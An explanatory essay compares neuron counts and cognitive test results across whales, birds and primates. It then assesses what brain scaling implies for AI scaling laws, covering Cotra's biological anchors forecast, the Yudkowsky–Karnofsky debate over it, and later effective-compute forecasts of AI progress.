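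The teams may have disagreed about which cells were neurons, or the NeuN antibody may have worked poorly on the whale's cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their count of non-neuronal cells agrees with the stereological one. But missing 9.6 billion neurons would have raised their count of other cells in the cortex by only about 8%, too little to notice. Better evidence for the low figure is that the same antibody detected the expected number of neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, and that the cortical count fits a rule that holds for dozens of other species. About 3 billion is the more likely number for the minke whale, though it rests on a single animal.

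Dolphin neuron counts are less certain. The minke is a baleen whale, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues only assume that its rule extends to toothed whales, which include dolphins. Density should fall as brains grow, but Ridgway's team, using the same method for both, found a higher density in the killer whale, a dolphin, than in a Cuvier's beaked whale with a brain a third as large. Dolphins may therefore pack their neurons more densely than other whales do. If the killer whale's neuron count is too high by the same factor of four as the old minke count, the true number is about 11 billion, between a gorilla's and a person's.

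### Testing ability across species

For decades, biologists compared animals by encephalization quotient, which is a species' brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. People score about 7 to 8, whales about 3 and the African elephant 1.3. The quotient predicts cognitive ability poorly even among primates. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than the great apes, but the apes behave more flexibly and do better on cognitive tests.

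In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted the test performance of non-human primates better than the encephalization quotient did. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a larger experiment from 2014, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In one task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching round to its open end. The experimenters then replaced it with a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. In the other task, the animal watched as food that had always been in one place was moved to another. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social group predicted little.

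Neither study can show whether brain size or neuron number matters, because in primates the exponent is close to 1 and the two rise almost in proportion. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel argued that neuron number matters. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of neurons in the pallium the strongest known anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates. The pallium is the cortex in mammals and the matching part of the forebrain in birds. Testing this requires animals whose brain size and neuron number are less closely linked, and birds are the best available.

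Birds have small brains with tightly packed neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium of the raven, whose brain weighs about 14 g. That is about 70% as many neurons as a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, in a brain with 15% of the mass. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes at holding back a direct reach. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that brain size predicted the scores among birds, even though the birds matched primates with much larger brains.

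Ravens and chimpanzees scored equally, although a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 30 times as much as a raven's and has five to six times as many cortical neurons. Neuron number therefore explains the ravens' performance better than brain size does, but only in part.

Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, tested great tits on the transparent cylinder task. The birds succeeded 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes. A great tit's brain has 3% of the volume of a raven's and 0.1% of a chimpanzee's. Even if its neurons were twice as dense as a raven's, it would have only about 1% as many as a chimpanzee. The guppies in *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* had even smaller brains, more than 100 times smaller than those of the smallest species in MacLean's experiment.

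The simplest conclusion is that the cylinder task is a poor test of intelligence. The raven study classes this kind of restraint, in which an animal only has to stop a movement, among the less demanding of the mental skills that control behaviour. Because guppies can pass the test, it can't do much to rank apes. Discounting it removes an objection to neuron counts, but also weakens the 2014 result that supported absolute brain size.

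Other tests give mixed evidence. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, cites links between brain size and tool use, social learning and innovation in mammals and birds, but calls the general hypothesis "highly controversial". Among 39 carnivore species, those with larger brains relative to body size were more successful at solving problems. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* found a significant effect of brain size on short-term memory across 41 primate species, although the memory measure was noisy.

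### Differences within a species

Comparing members of one species avoids many of the differences in body, diet and brain layout that complicate comparisons between species. Breeding experiments are the cleanest of these comparisons. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that when guppies are bred for larger brains, their neuron number increases in proportion to brain size. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of a dispute about the brains of extinct animals, cites evidence that these guppies also do better on cognitive tests, but adds that a study of laboratory mice found no such effect of neuron number.

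In people, brain volume correlates weakly with intelligence test scores. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) used brain scans from about 13,600 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Squaring these correlations shows that brain volume statistically accounts for about 4 to 6% of the variation in scores.

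These studies provide little evidence about neurons, because scanners measure volume and nobody can count the neurons of a living person. Volume may be a poor substitute. In the five women's brains that Goriely reanalysed, the lightest, at 1,014 g, had as many neurons as one of 1,289 g and more than the three heaviest. Five brains are too few to rule out a relationship, but if neuron number follows volume only loosely in people, its correlation with test scores could be stronger or weaker than the weak correlation found for volume. Research that estimates neuron numbers from other features of the scans has found that they have a moderate influence on intelligence, with marked differences between men and women.

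### Bodies, habitats and wiring

Critics object to ranking distant species on one scale. Logan, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Brain Size*, argue that the field treats human-like cognition as the benchmark and assumes a simple relationship between brain size and complex behaviour. A test designed around what apes do well can underrate an animal that relies on smell or echolocation, and scores also depend on an animal's motivation and experience with the apparatus.

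Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, adds that brains are organized differently in different groups of mammals. Monkeys and apes have on average about twice as much neocortex as carnivores with the same size of medulla, the lowest part of the brain. A correlation across all mammals may therefore reflect differences between a few large groups, which also differ in many ways besides neuron number, so a hundred species from three groups can provide little more evidence than three data points.

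Habitat can also affect the number of neurons for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Neurons use a lot of oxygen, and Ridgway and colleagues found fewer neurons in whales that make long dives. The beaked whale species they studied can stay down for over two hours, while killer whales can stay down for little more than ten minutes. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues discuss the possibility that whales evolved large brains partly to keep the brain warm in cold water. In the minke whale, all cortical neurons contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with around 35% in hoofed animals.

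Counting neurons also ignores differences between them and in how they are arranged. Minke whale neurons have shorter dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and fewer contact points on them than giraffe neurons do, though the giraffe's brain is much smaller. The whale's cortex lacks the layer that receives most sensory input in primates, and a bird's pallium has clusters of cells where a mammal's cortex has layers. Elephant neurons are, on average, 10 to 40 times larger than those in other mammals' grey matter. Biologists don't know how much these differences matter for thinking, but they could make a billion neurons more capable in one species than in another, much as one network design can perform better than another with the same number of parameters.

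*Beyond Brain Size* recommends comparing closely related species that behave differently, so that bodies and brain plans vary less. Such comparisons can have small samples, however. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* found that neither absolute nor relative brain size predicted how well lemurs used social cues, but the analysis covered only about six species, so it could have detected only a very strong effect.

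## What brain scaling can and cannot say about AI

AI researchers have drawn two main arguments from the scaling of brains. The first is that the human brain is evidence that enlarging a neural network, without redesigning it, can produce new abilities. The second is that estimates of the computation brains perform can help predict how much training compute a very capable AI will need. Both apply findings about brains to artificial networks, which differ from brains much more than a transformer differs from a recurrent network.

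### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

The argument for enlargement has three steps:

1. The human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger.
2. Its size gave people abilities that other primates lack.
3. Artificial networks resemble brains closely enough that enlarging them will have the same effect.

In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020), the mathematician David Mumford sees hardly any difference in design between the mouse cortex, with about 13 million neurons, and the human cortex, with 16 billion. Both have six layers, the same main type of cell and the same links to the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. This is surprising, because companies and governments have to reorganize when they grow a thousandfold. Mumford saw AI designs hold up under growth in the same way. In lectures he trains a network with 12 weights to separate points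 inside a circle from points outside it, and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, learned by much the same step-by-step adjustment.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, turns this into a general claim. The "strong" form of the hypothesis is that once someone finds a design that scales, ever larger versions will develop more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on many varied tasks. The essay compares this to the way human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. Its main evidence was GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples, although OpenAI hadn't designed it to. The essay also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but it compares GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats. In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73.

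### Whether only the size changed

Herculano-Houzel (2012), *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, is the usual source for the first step. The human brain's total neuron count fits the primate rule, but its cortex has fewer neurons than the rule predicts. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* questions the related finding that the human brain is only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of human body mass, because the fit behind that finding ignored the species' shared ancestry.

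Mumford's comparison between mouse and human has a different problem in that rodent and primate brains follow different scaling rules. By the rodent rule, a mouse's cortex of about 0.2 g would have to grow to roughly 30 kg to hold as many neurons as a person's. Primates kept the six layers but changed how neuron size grows with neuron number, which changed a scaling exponent. This suggests that in AI, too, a design change that looks minor in small models can determine which architectures can grow.

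Some wiring has also changed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Mumford mentions the large human prefrontal lobe and a small set of unusual neurons called von Economo cells, and judges that neither needed major rewiring. A bundle of fibres that links the language areas reaches much further into the temporal lobe in people than in chimpanzees. These changes might matter as little as the small refinements between versions of the transformer, or they might have made language possible. We can't test this by enlarging a chimpanzee's brain without changing its wiring.

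### Culture and childhood

People might owe their unusual abilities more to each other than to brain size. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, accepts that people have about as many cortical neurons as their total neuron count predicts, but attributes much of human success to "collective computation", in which networks of people share, filter and recombine ideas. Over the past 12,000 years, since before farming, the human population has grown about 800-fold and its total energy use about 17,000-fold, with no comparable change in the human brain.

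Chimpanzees also live in groups but have built nothing like human culture, so a larger brain may have been necessary for culture to accumulate. Even then, brain size would be only one requirement among several. The objection that human abilities depend on culture is also weaker for language models than it first seems, because they train on what people have already written and don't have to reinvent skills such as arithmetic.

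Childhood further complicates the comparison. Mumford notes that the brain's longest connections become fully active only in adolescence. In scaling-law terms, human evolution increased both the size of the network and the amount of training. If a person has 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, with the same number of synapses on each, and learns for twice as long, the person's training uses five times the compute. With the corrected exponent from the 2022 law, 0.178, that would remove about 25% of the reducible loss.

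A fivefold increase is modest by AI standards, but the difference between chimpanzee and human achievements is enormous. Either small reductions in error matter a great deal for some abilities, or something besides scale contributed. Gwern leans towards the first explanation, arguing that most everyday actions are easy for anyone and that people differ in rare, novel situations, where mistakes add little to average error but can ruin a life.

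### Which network corresponds to the cortex

The strongest objection to the last step is that the mammalian cortex is a design evolution had already found, and biologists study its scaling because it scaled. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes to DeepMind a "weak" version of the claim, in which researchers must invent the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain before they can scale the parts up. The range of brains from mouse to human fits the weak version as well as the strong one. It shows that a good design can scale, but not that the transformer is such a design.

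Mumford writes that mammal brains differ so much from those of birds and reptiles that biologists have no universally agreed way of matching their parts. Yet ravens do about as well as chimpanzees on some tests of self-control, so more than one brain layout can support flexible behaviour.

Mumford thought that to reach general intelligence, AI would need memory at its higher levels, feedback from higher to lower levels, a more modular structure, and perhaps something like the hippocampus, which stores recent memories before passing some of them to the cortex. Gwern thought that architecture mattered less, and that even recurrent networks would probably have worked, because transformers seemed to "mostly be about efficiency". But in the LSTM experiments, the LSTM's disadvantage widened with scale, and such a gap in efficiency can become too large to close with more compute.

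In 2020, brains were among the best evidence that one broad design could keep improving as it was scaled up by many factors of ten. There is now direct evidence from AI, which deserves more weight than the comparison with primates. The largest known training run used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still falling in 2026.

### Matching brains to scaling laws

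To use brain data in a scaling law, researchers have to decide what in a brain corresponds to each quantity in the formula.

| Artificial network | Nearest counterpart in a brain | Rough human value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Synapses, the connections between neurons | 300 trillion |
| Training tokens | Experience | Under 5 billion tokens, if all of it were reading |
| Training compute | Computation by the brain while growing up | 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP |
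| Loss | None that anyone has measured as brains grow | – |

A neuron corresponds to a unit in a neural network and its synapses to parameters, so an estimate of the brain's parameter count depends heavily on the number of synapses per neuron. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates that the brain's two main language areas have 400 to 700 million neurons, with about 1,000 parameters each. That gives 400 to 700 billion parameters, close to the 540 billion of PaLM, a Google model of the time. But Mumford estimates that the largest human cortical cells have up to 30,000 synapses. If every neuron had that many, the same areas would have 12 to 21 trillion parameters.

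Experience is even harder to convert into training tokens. Epoch AI cites a reading speed of about 3 to 4 words a second. At that rate, someone who read without pause or sleep for 32 years would get through about 3.5 billion words, or fewer than 5 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 300 times as much text. If each of the reader's 300 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, that is about 0.00002 tokens per parameter, a millionth of the 20 that suits a transformer.

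People therefore either learn far more from each word than language models do, or learn mostly from something else. Both are probably true. Mumford points out that a child may learn a word after hearing it once, and that babies learn to see in a moving world while moving their own hands, which gives them much richer data than still pictures. Some of the learning may also have happened in advance, through evolution. But the human genome holds less than a billion bytes, so it can't specify hundreds of trillions of synapses one by one. It could encode a good brain design and good learning rules, which in AI would count as architecture.

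Estimates of the brain's computation vary widely because nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a neuron's activity is equivalent to. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the best understood part of the visual system, to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. That makes 10²² FLOP over 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI's summary of a later forecast gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for the same period.

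The most serious gap is the lack of a loss curve for brains. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English text, and estimated an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses about 0.7 as the human level. This gives one data point for one species, but estimating a scaling exponent requires measurements from at least two brain sizes and a value for the lowest achievable loss. Other animals can't take Shannon's test, and animal cognition tests can't replace it because they don't measure error on a common prediction task.

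### Would a doubled brain take 60 years to train?

Without a measured curve, Gros applies relations from machine learning to the brain to ask why human brains didn't grow even larger. Gros assumes that training compute grows as the square of the number of parameters and that a standard human brain takes 15 years to train. A brain twice as large would then take four times as long, or 60 years. Once trained, it would win two out of three contests against the standard brain, according to the relation from the game-playing experiments. Gros adds that performance in machine learning stays fairly flat for most of training and rises late, so a person with the doubled brain would lag behind for the first 40 or 50 years and gain little evolutionary advantage from it.

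Gros offers this as a hypothesis and has no brain data to test it. The calculation depends on several assumptions, and the one about time looks wrong. Compute is the speed of computation multiplied by time, and a brain with twice as many synapses, all working at once, also performs about twice as many operations per second. Four times the compute would therefore take twice as long, or 30 years. The formula C ≈ 6ND leads to the same result, since a person spends the time gathering the experience D, which only doubles.

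The assumption that compute grows with the square of model size is also uncertain. It follows from the 2022 rule for language models, in which model size and data grow together. In the game experiments by Neumann and Gros, the best network size grew as C^0.62, so doubling the size takes 3.1 times the compute. With that exponent, the answer would be 46 years, even if compute and time were equivalent.

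The larger brain would not necessarily lag, either. Under the corrected constants of the 2022 law, doubling a well-balanced model's size without adding data removes about 11% of its reducible loss, and doubling the data as well removes 22%. A doubled brain with the usual 15 years of experience should therefore already be slightly ahead of a normal one. It would fall behind only if experience were so scarce that the larger network memorized instead of generalizing. Loss also usually falls fastest early in pretraining, while late, sudden improvement is typical of particular skills and all-or-nothing scores.

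Gros accepts that metabolic cost may have limited brain size instead. That seems the simpler explanation, since the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up only about 2% of its mass. *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of primate brain evolution, also discusses geometric and biophysical limits.

### More neurons or more complicated ones

Most artificial networks use simple units that add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the sum. A cortical neuron may process inputs separately on different branches and keep traces of past activity. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tests whether that complexity is worth the resources it uses. In its recurrent networks, each artificial neuron contains a small network and several memory values that fade at different speeds, so the number of neurons,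 the complexity of each neuron and the number of connections can be varied separately.

The networks learned two tasks. In one, they added two spoken digits, encoded as pulses like those from the inner ear. In the other, they predicted the next character in 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. Adding neurons helped, and so did making each neuron more complex. With a fixed number of parameters, however, the best networks had a moderate number of moderately complex neurons, while networks with very many simple neurons or a few elaborate ones did badly.

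As the number of parameters grew, the best networks had both more neurons and more complex ones. On the Wikipedia task, quadrupling the parameters moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Increasing the memory values per neuron in proportion to the square root of the neuron count gave close to the best results on both tasks over a roughly thousandfold range of parameter counts. Under this rule, the parameters per neuron grow in proportion to the neuron count, so a network with four times the parameters has twice as many neurons, each with twice as many parameters.

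Spieler and colleagues explain this by treating each neuron as a noisy channel. Extra parameters make a neuron's output more accurate, with diminishing returns, until it stops improving. Extra neurons add channels, but these increasingly carry the same information. A formula with four fitted constants reproduced the shape of the trade-off and how it shifted with the budget.

In these networks, performance rose much faster with neuron number when the connections per neuron grew in proportion. This matters for ranking brains by neuron count, because two species with the same number of neurons could gain different amounts from adding more. Spieler and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, which found that human cortical neurons are functionally more complex because of the shape of their branches and the behaviour of their synapses. If they are more complex than the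 neurons of other primates, the human brain isn't simply a larger version of other primate brains.

The experiments can't show that real brains follow the recipe. They used a single family of artificial neurons, trained by a method that brains probably don't use, and they limited the number of parameters, whereas an animal is limited by energy. The best balance still fell between the extremes when the experiments fixed computation or running time instead of parameters, so it isn't only an effect of how the budget was set.

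### How the biological anchors estimate works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to base an AI forecast on brains. Cotra's draft report estimates when developers will be able to afford the training compute for a "transformative model". According to Epoch AI's step-by-step summary, this is a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

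Cotra first estimates how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. Since nobody had trained one, she uses the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and tries six ways of counting the compute that went into it, which she calls biological anchors.

| Anchor | Assumption about the compute needed | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
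| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing, 1 second to 17 minutes of data per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, one parameter per byte of the genome, years of data per lesson | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like processing, 17 minutes to 12 days of data per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like processing, 12 days to 32 years of data per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
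| Evolution | As much as all animals' neurons have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The anchors lower than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 30%, and including the medium-horizon anchor raises this to 60%, so the median of the combined estimate is around 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors, which multiply three quantities. The first is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra sets this equal to the brain's rate. The second is the number of training examples, which is estimated from the model's parameter count using a scaling law. The third is the horizon, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. One sentence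 may be enough for a model that answers questions about single sentences, while a model that runs a company could need months of activity. Cotra calls the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, and the medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000.

The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Its total of 10⁴¹ FLOP, spread over a billion years, comes to about 3,000 operations per second for each ancestor. This total leaves out any computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved, so it isn't as safe an upper limit as its size suggests.

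The other half of the forecast concerns affordability. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it fell a millionfold. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Combining all this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

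### Where architecture becomes a multiplier

The last of those assumptions is how new designs enter the forecast. If algorithms halve the requirement every T years, the compute needed t years after 2020 is

C(t) = C₂₀₂₀ × 2^(−t/T)

With a halving time T of 2.5 years, ten years of progress cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 16. The formula treats a new architecture as equivalent to the 2020 one with more compute, and it applies the same multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10³⁴. That is correct only if the architectures have the same scaling exponent, which is roughly true of competitive ones. Cotra's median estimate is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute. Over that range, the difference in scaling exponent between the LSTM and the transformer would change the multiplier about 1,200-fold.

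The comparison with the brain also assumes that design only multiplies the effect of compute. It uses the brain's operations per second to estimate how much compute an artificial network needs, although the two learn differently and from very different data.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computing power in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is a series of imagined dialogues, starting in 1988 with Moravec, who predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, his figure for the brain, by about 2010. He expected strong AI to arrive at the same time, but it had not arrived when supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

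Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Only available computing power can be read off a graph, and forecasting it well isn't enough, because almost nobody knows anything about how much is required. His objection to Cotra is that parameter counts and training examples may not even be relevant to the first design that succeeds, which might contain large parts that aren't neural networks.

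Yudkowsky also argues that a mind needn't use as much computation as a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must do in parallel what a chip could do with fewer operations one step after another. This argument is reasonable, but his point about energy is weaker. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. That is a fact about the brain's hardware, and it doesn't show that the brain's algorithms waste operations.

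Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism misunderstands what the estimate is for. In her report, Cotra allows for other routes to transformative AI. She reasons that by the time developers can afford one brute-force route, someone will have built it by that route or a cheaper one. This puts a soft upper limit on the date. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this bounding rather than pinpointing.

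Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An upper limit is valid only if the brute-force route works at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at around the ability of GPT-4. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought that something not far from GPT, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. The forecast from brain compute therefore depends on the argument from the enlarged primate brain, because it assumes that a design like the transformer will keep improving when enlarged. Both men were relying on judgement, since neither had a scaling curve that extended far enough to settle the question.

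They also disagreed about Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 2050, exactly 30 years after the report. Karnofsky replied that his median was 40 years, that others had got 15 or less from the same report, and that Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 now looks impressive for one made in 1988. The exchange settles little, because a suspicious date doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

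### How the forecast looks now

Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with six years of later data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times more efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 3 times. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute, which combines actual compute with better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had assumed.

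In a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the forecast by about nine years. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, or 10¹¹ times as much. Steady growth of 3.6 times a year would reach the anchor in about 20 years, by 2040. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth in spending and declines in price to slow.) Growth of 10.7 times a year would reach it in under 11 years, around 2031. Alexander reports a similar result from a fuller calculation. The analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model and got 2030.

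Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by generalizing from one easy task. The estimate relied on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed an even slower rate, reasoning that gains on a narrow benchmark probably overstated gains on harder tasks. Later research found that algorithms improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. This could be because algorithmic gains grow with scale or, more simply, because researchers had already found the easy improvements on old tasks.

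Alexander concludes that progress has mostly been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that no paradigm change of the kind Yudkowsky expected has happened. The main break in the trend came around 2024, when models began to use much more compute to answer questions. But he credits Yudkowsky with the argument that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better.

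That verdict seems about right on saturation. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell well below GPT-4's in 2026, although the company hasn't said how much the design has changed since GPT-4. But Yudkowsky deserves more credit for his warning about the inputs. He said that computing power could be extrapolated but that improvement in knowledge was much harder to measure. Computing power grew roughly as forecast, and the main error was in the improvement in knowledge.

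The anchors themselves are harder to check. METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, which is in the range of the medium horizon. If these models used no more compute than the largest known training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, their training was equivalent to at most about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 standards. Even the short-horizon median is about 300 times higher. Cotra's horizon describes the data needed to improve a model, not the length of tasks it can do, and these models haven't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Still, the gap suggests either that the brain-based figures were too high for much of what people wanted from AI, or that algorithms have improved by more than a constant multiplier can express.

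The corrected date of 2030 is weak evidence that the method works. Alexander notes that the date matches current expectations, but many current forecasts rely on the same trends in compute and algorithms, so some agreement was likely whether or not the brain is a good guide.

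## Forecasting AI progress when designs change

Most current forecasts extrapolate growth in compute and improvements in methods, then use the scores of existing models to estimate the resulting capability. They no longer use Cotra's brain-based estimate of how much compute a powerful model needs.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is a run's training compute times its compute multiplier, which measures how efficient the run's methods are relative to a reference set. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho calls growth in the multiplier "software progress" because it comes from better training data as well as better algorithms.

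The fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute matches two other figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2. Software progress is much less certain. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Multiplying this by the fivefold growth in compute, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, or 1.7 factors of ten, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold across Ho's interval.

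The last step maps effective compute to ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho assumes for illustration, each tenfold increase adds 14/1.7, or 8.2, points. With an older estimate of threefold software progress, effective compute grows only 15-fold a year and each tenfold increase adds 11.9 points. Both versions fit the past equally well because they are calculated from the same 14-point yearly rise. Their forecasts differ only if one of the inputs changes.

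Training compute is the input most likely to change, since the chip capacity added each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do if software progress itself depends on compute. Their measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes skilled people) that a model completes at a given success rate. They start from two equations:

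Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, C is training compute and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

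growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If F is a power law with exponent γ, and if experiments and training each keep a fixed share of total compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress slows too. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows after about 2028, to project when AI will complete month-long tasks. The slowdown delays this from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period.

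The table applies these ideas to the capability index, comparing a fall in compute growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year with a complete stop.

| Assumption about software progress | Points a year, compute growing 2.5-fold | Points a year, compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year whatever happens to compute | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| 3-fold a year whatever happens to compute | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| Proportional to compute growth | 8.0 | falls towards 0 |

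The cause of software progress matters more here than its past speed. The evidence for the last row is thin, though. Whitfill and colleagues checked their power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but barely in recipe. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within these families, and 95% after a correction for runs that weren't compute-optimal. The relation still bent downwards somewhat at the largest sizes. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that compute, not researchers, limits experiments, which rules out any runaway in which AI does the research.

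### Where a new architecture enters

A design that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale is easy to forecast with, because it becomes part of A. The trend stays smooth if such gains are many and small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described companies finding multipliers of about 1.2 frequently, 2 sometimes and 10 rarely. Tenfold progress in a year would take 13 multipliers of 1.2, or three or four of 2, and the timing of any one would barely affect the trend. A single tenfold gain would make a forecast wrong by about seven months of trend. Multipliers also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with transformer refinements, so a forecaster can't simply multiply gains that were measured separately.

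Scale-dependent gains cause a subtler problem, because the multiplier keeps rising after the discovery. With the exponents from the LSTM experiment, a transformer's multiplier over an LSTM grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so fivefold annual growth in compute raises it 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the reference would record software progress of 1.9-fold a year even if nobody had discovered anything since the transformer, while one who used the transformer would record none. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that the measured rate depends on the reference algorithm. They suggest that progress may have looked so regular because compute grew steadily, more than because new ideas arrived steadily.

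Design can also change F itself, the mapping from effective compute to ability, as reasoning models did. Epoch AI reports that since reasoning models arrived, the frontier as a whole has gained 14 index points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the non-reasoning trend for two years from September 2024 would have predicted a gain of 12 points instead of the actual 28, even though the growth of training compute had not changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the Alignment Forum mirror GreaterWrong, reports a similar change in task length. Compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year, but then horizons began doubling about every 3.5 months while compute kept growing at its old rate.

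Even that break depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning had focused on other kinds of tasks.

### If compute stops growing

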